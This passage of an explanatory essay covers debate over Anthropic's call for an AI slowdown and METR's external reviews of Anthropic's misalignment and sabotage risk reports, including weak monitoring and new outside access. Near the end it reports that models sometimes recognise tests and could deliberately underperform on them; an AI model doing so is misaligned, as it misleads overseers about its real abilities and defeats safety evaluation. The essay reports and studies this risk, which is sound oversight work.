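Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, which did little to reassure people who distrust the companies. The Breakthrough essay mentions, but does not endorse, a suspicion that the industry's leaders want a slowdown because they can't afford their own race. Quartz said that an earlier essay by Amodei also read as "a positioning statement". A warning that AI could take over the internet suggests that the company's product is powerful, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

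Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made nearly the opposite complaint. He listed actions by Anthropic that don't fit its warnings, such as signing deals for $500 billion of computing power and dropping its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints Amodei's answer. Amodei conceded some mistakes but listed decisions that had cost the company money. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but didn't release them generally until June. He thinks this delay probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

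The warning may be true even if the company profits from it, but that motive is a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry days before Amodei's essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He could be wrong, but he had no product to promote. Amodei's forecast about a swarm will be easy to judge because its twelve-month period ends in September 2027.

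The other common criticism, made in the Breakthrough essay, is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that people already do with AI. This is partly right. Slower development would do nothing about romance scams, because today's models are already good enough for them. But some remedies would help with both, since a company that takes more care over everyday failures should also be better prepared for larger ones. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest at what he saw as the industry's carelessness, although thezvi says in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't very worried about extinction.

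### Safe for lack of ability

The best outside evidence on the danger from current models is a review that METR published in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

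The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already used similar reasoning, relying on the models' limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR accepted that the risk from automated research was very low because the model wasn't capable enough, although Anthropic's report hadn't shown it. Anthropic has since become less confident too, raising its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report.

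A system that is safe only because it lacks some ability doesn't stay safe as it improves, so people who rely on that limit have to notice when it's gone. Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the pace "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

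It may also be hard to notice when the limits no longer hold. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have become too easy to show how much better a new model is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that dangerous capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its analysis. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that models sometimes recognise a test and could deliberately do badly on it. If they did, a low score would not show that a model lacks the ability.

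Even if today's LLMs are safe because they lack understanding, someone has to check whether that still holds for each new model by testing what it can do.

Outsiders are now in a better position to check. On October 15, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same internal access as its own risk team, and it can't veto what they publish about risk, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). A month earlier, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued that such an arrangement wouldn't be enough, because METR has too few people and close social ties to the industry, and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.
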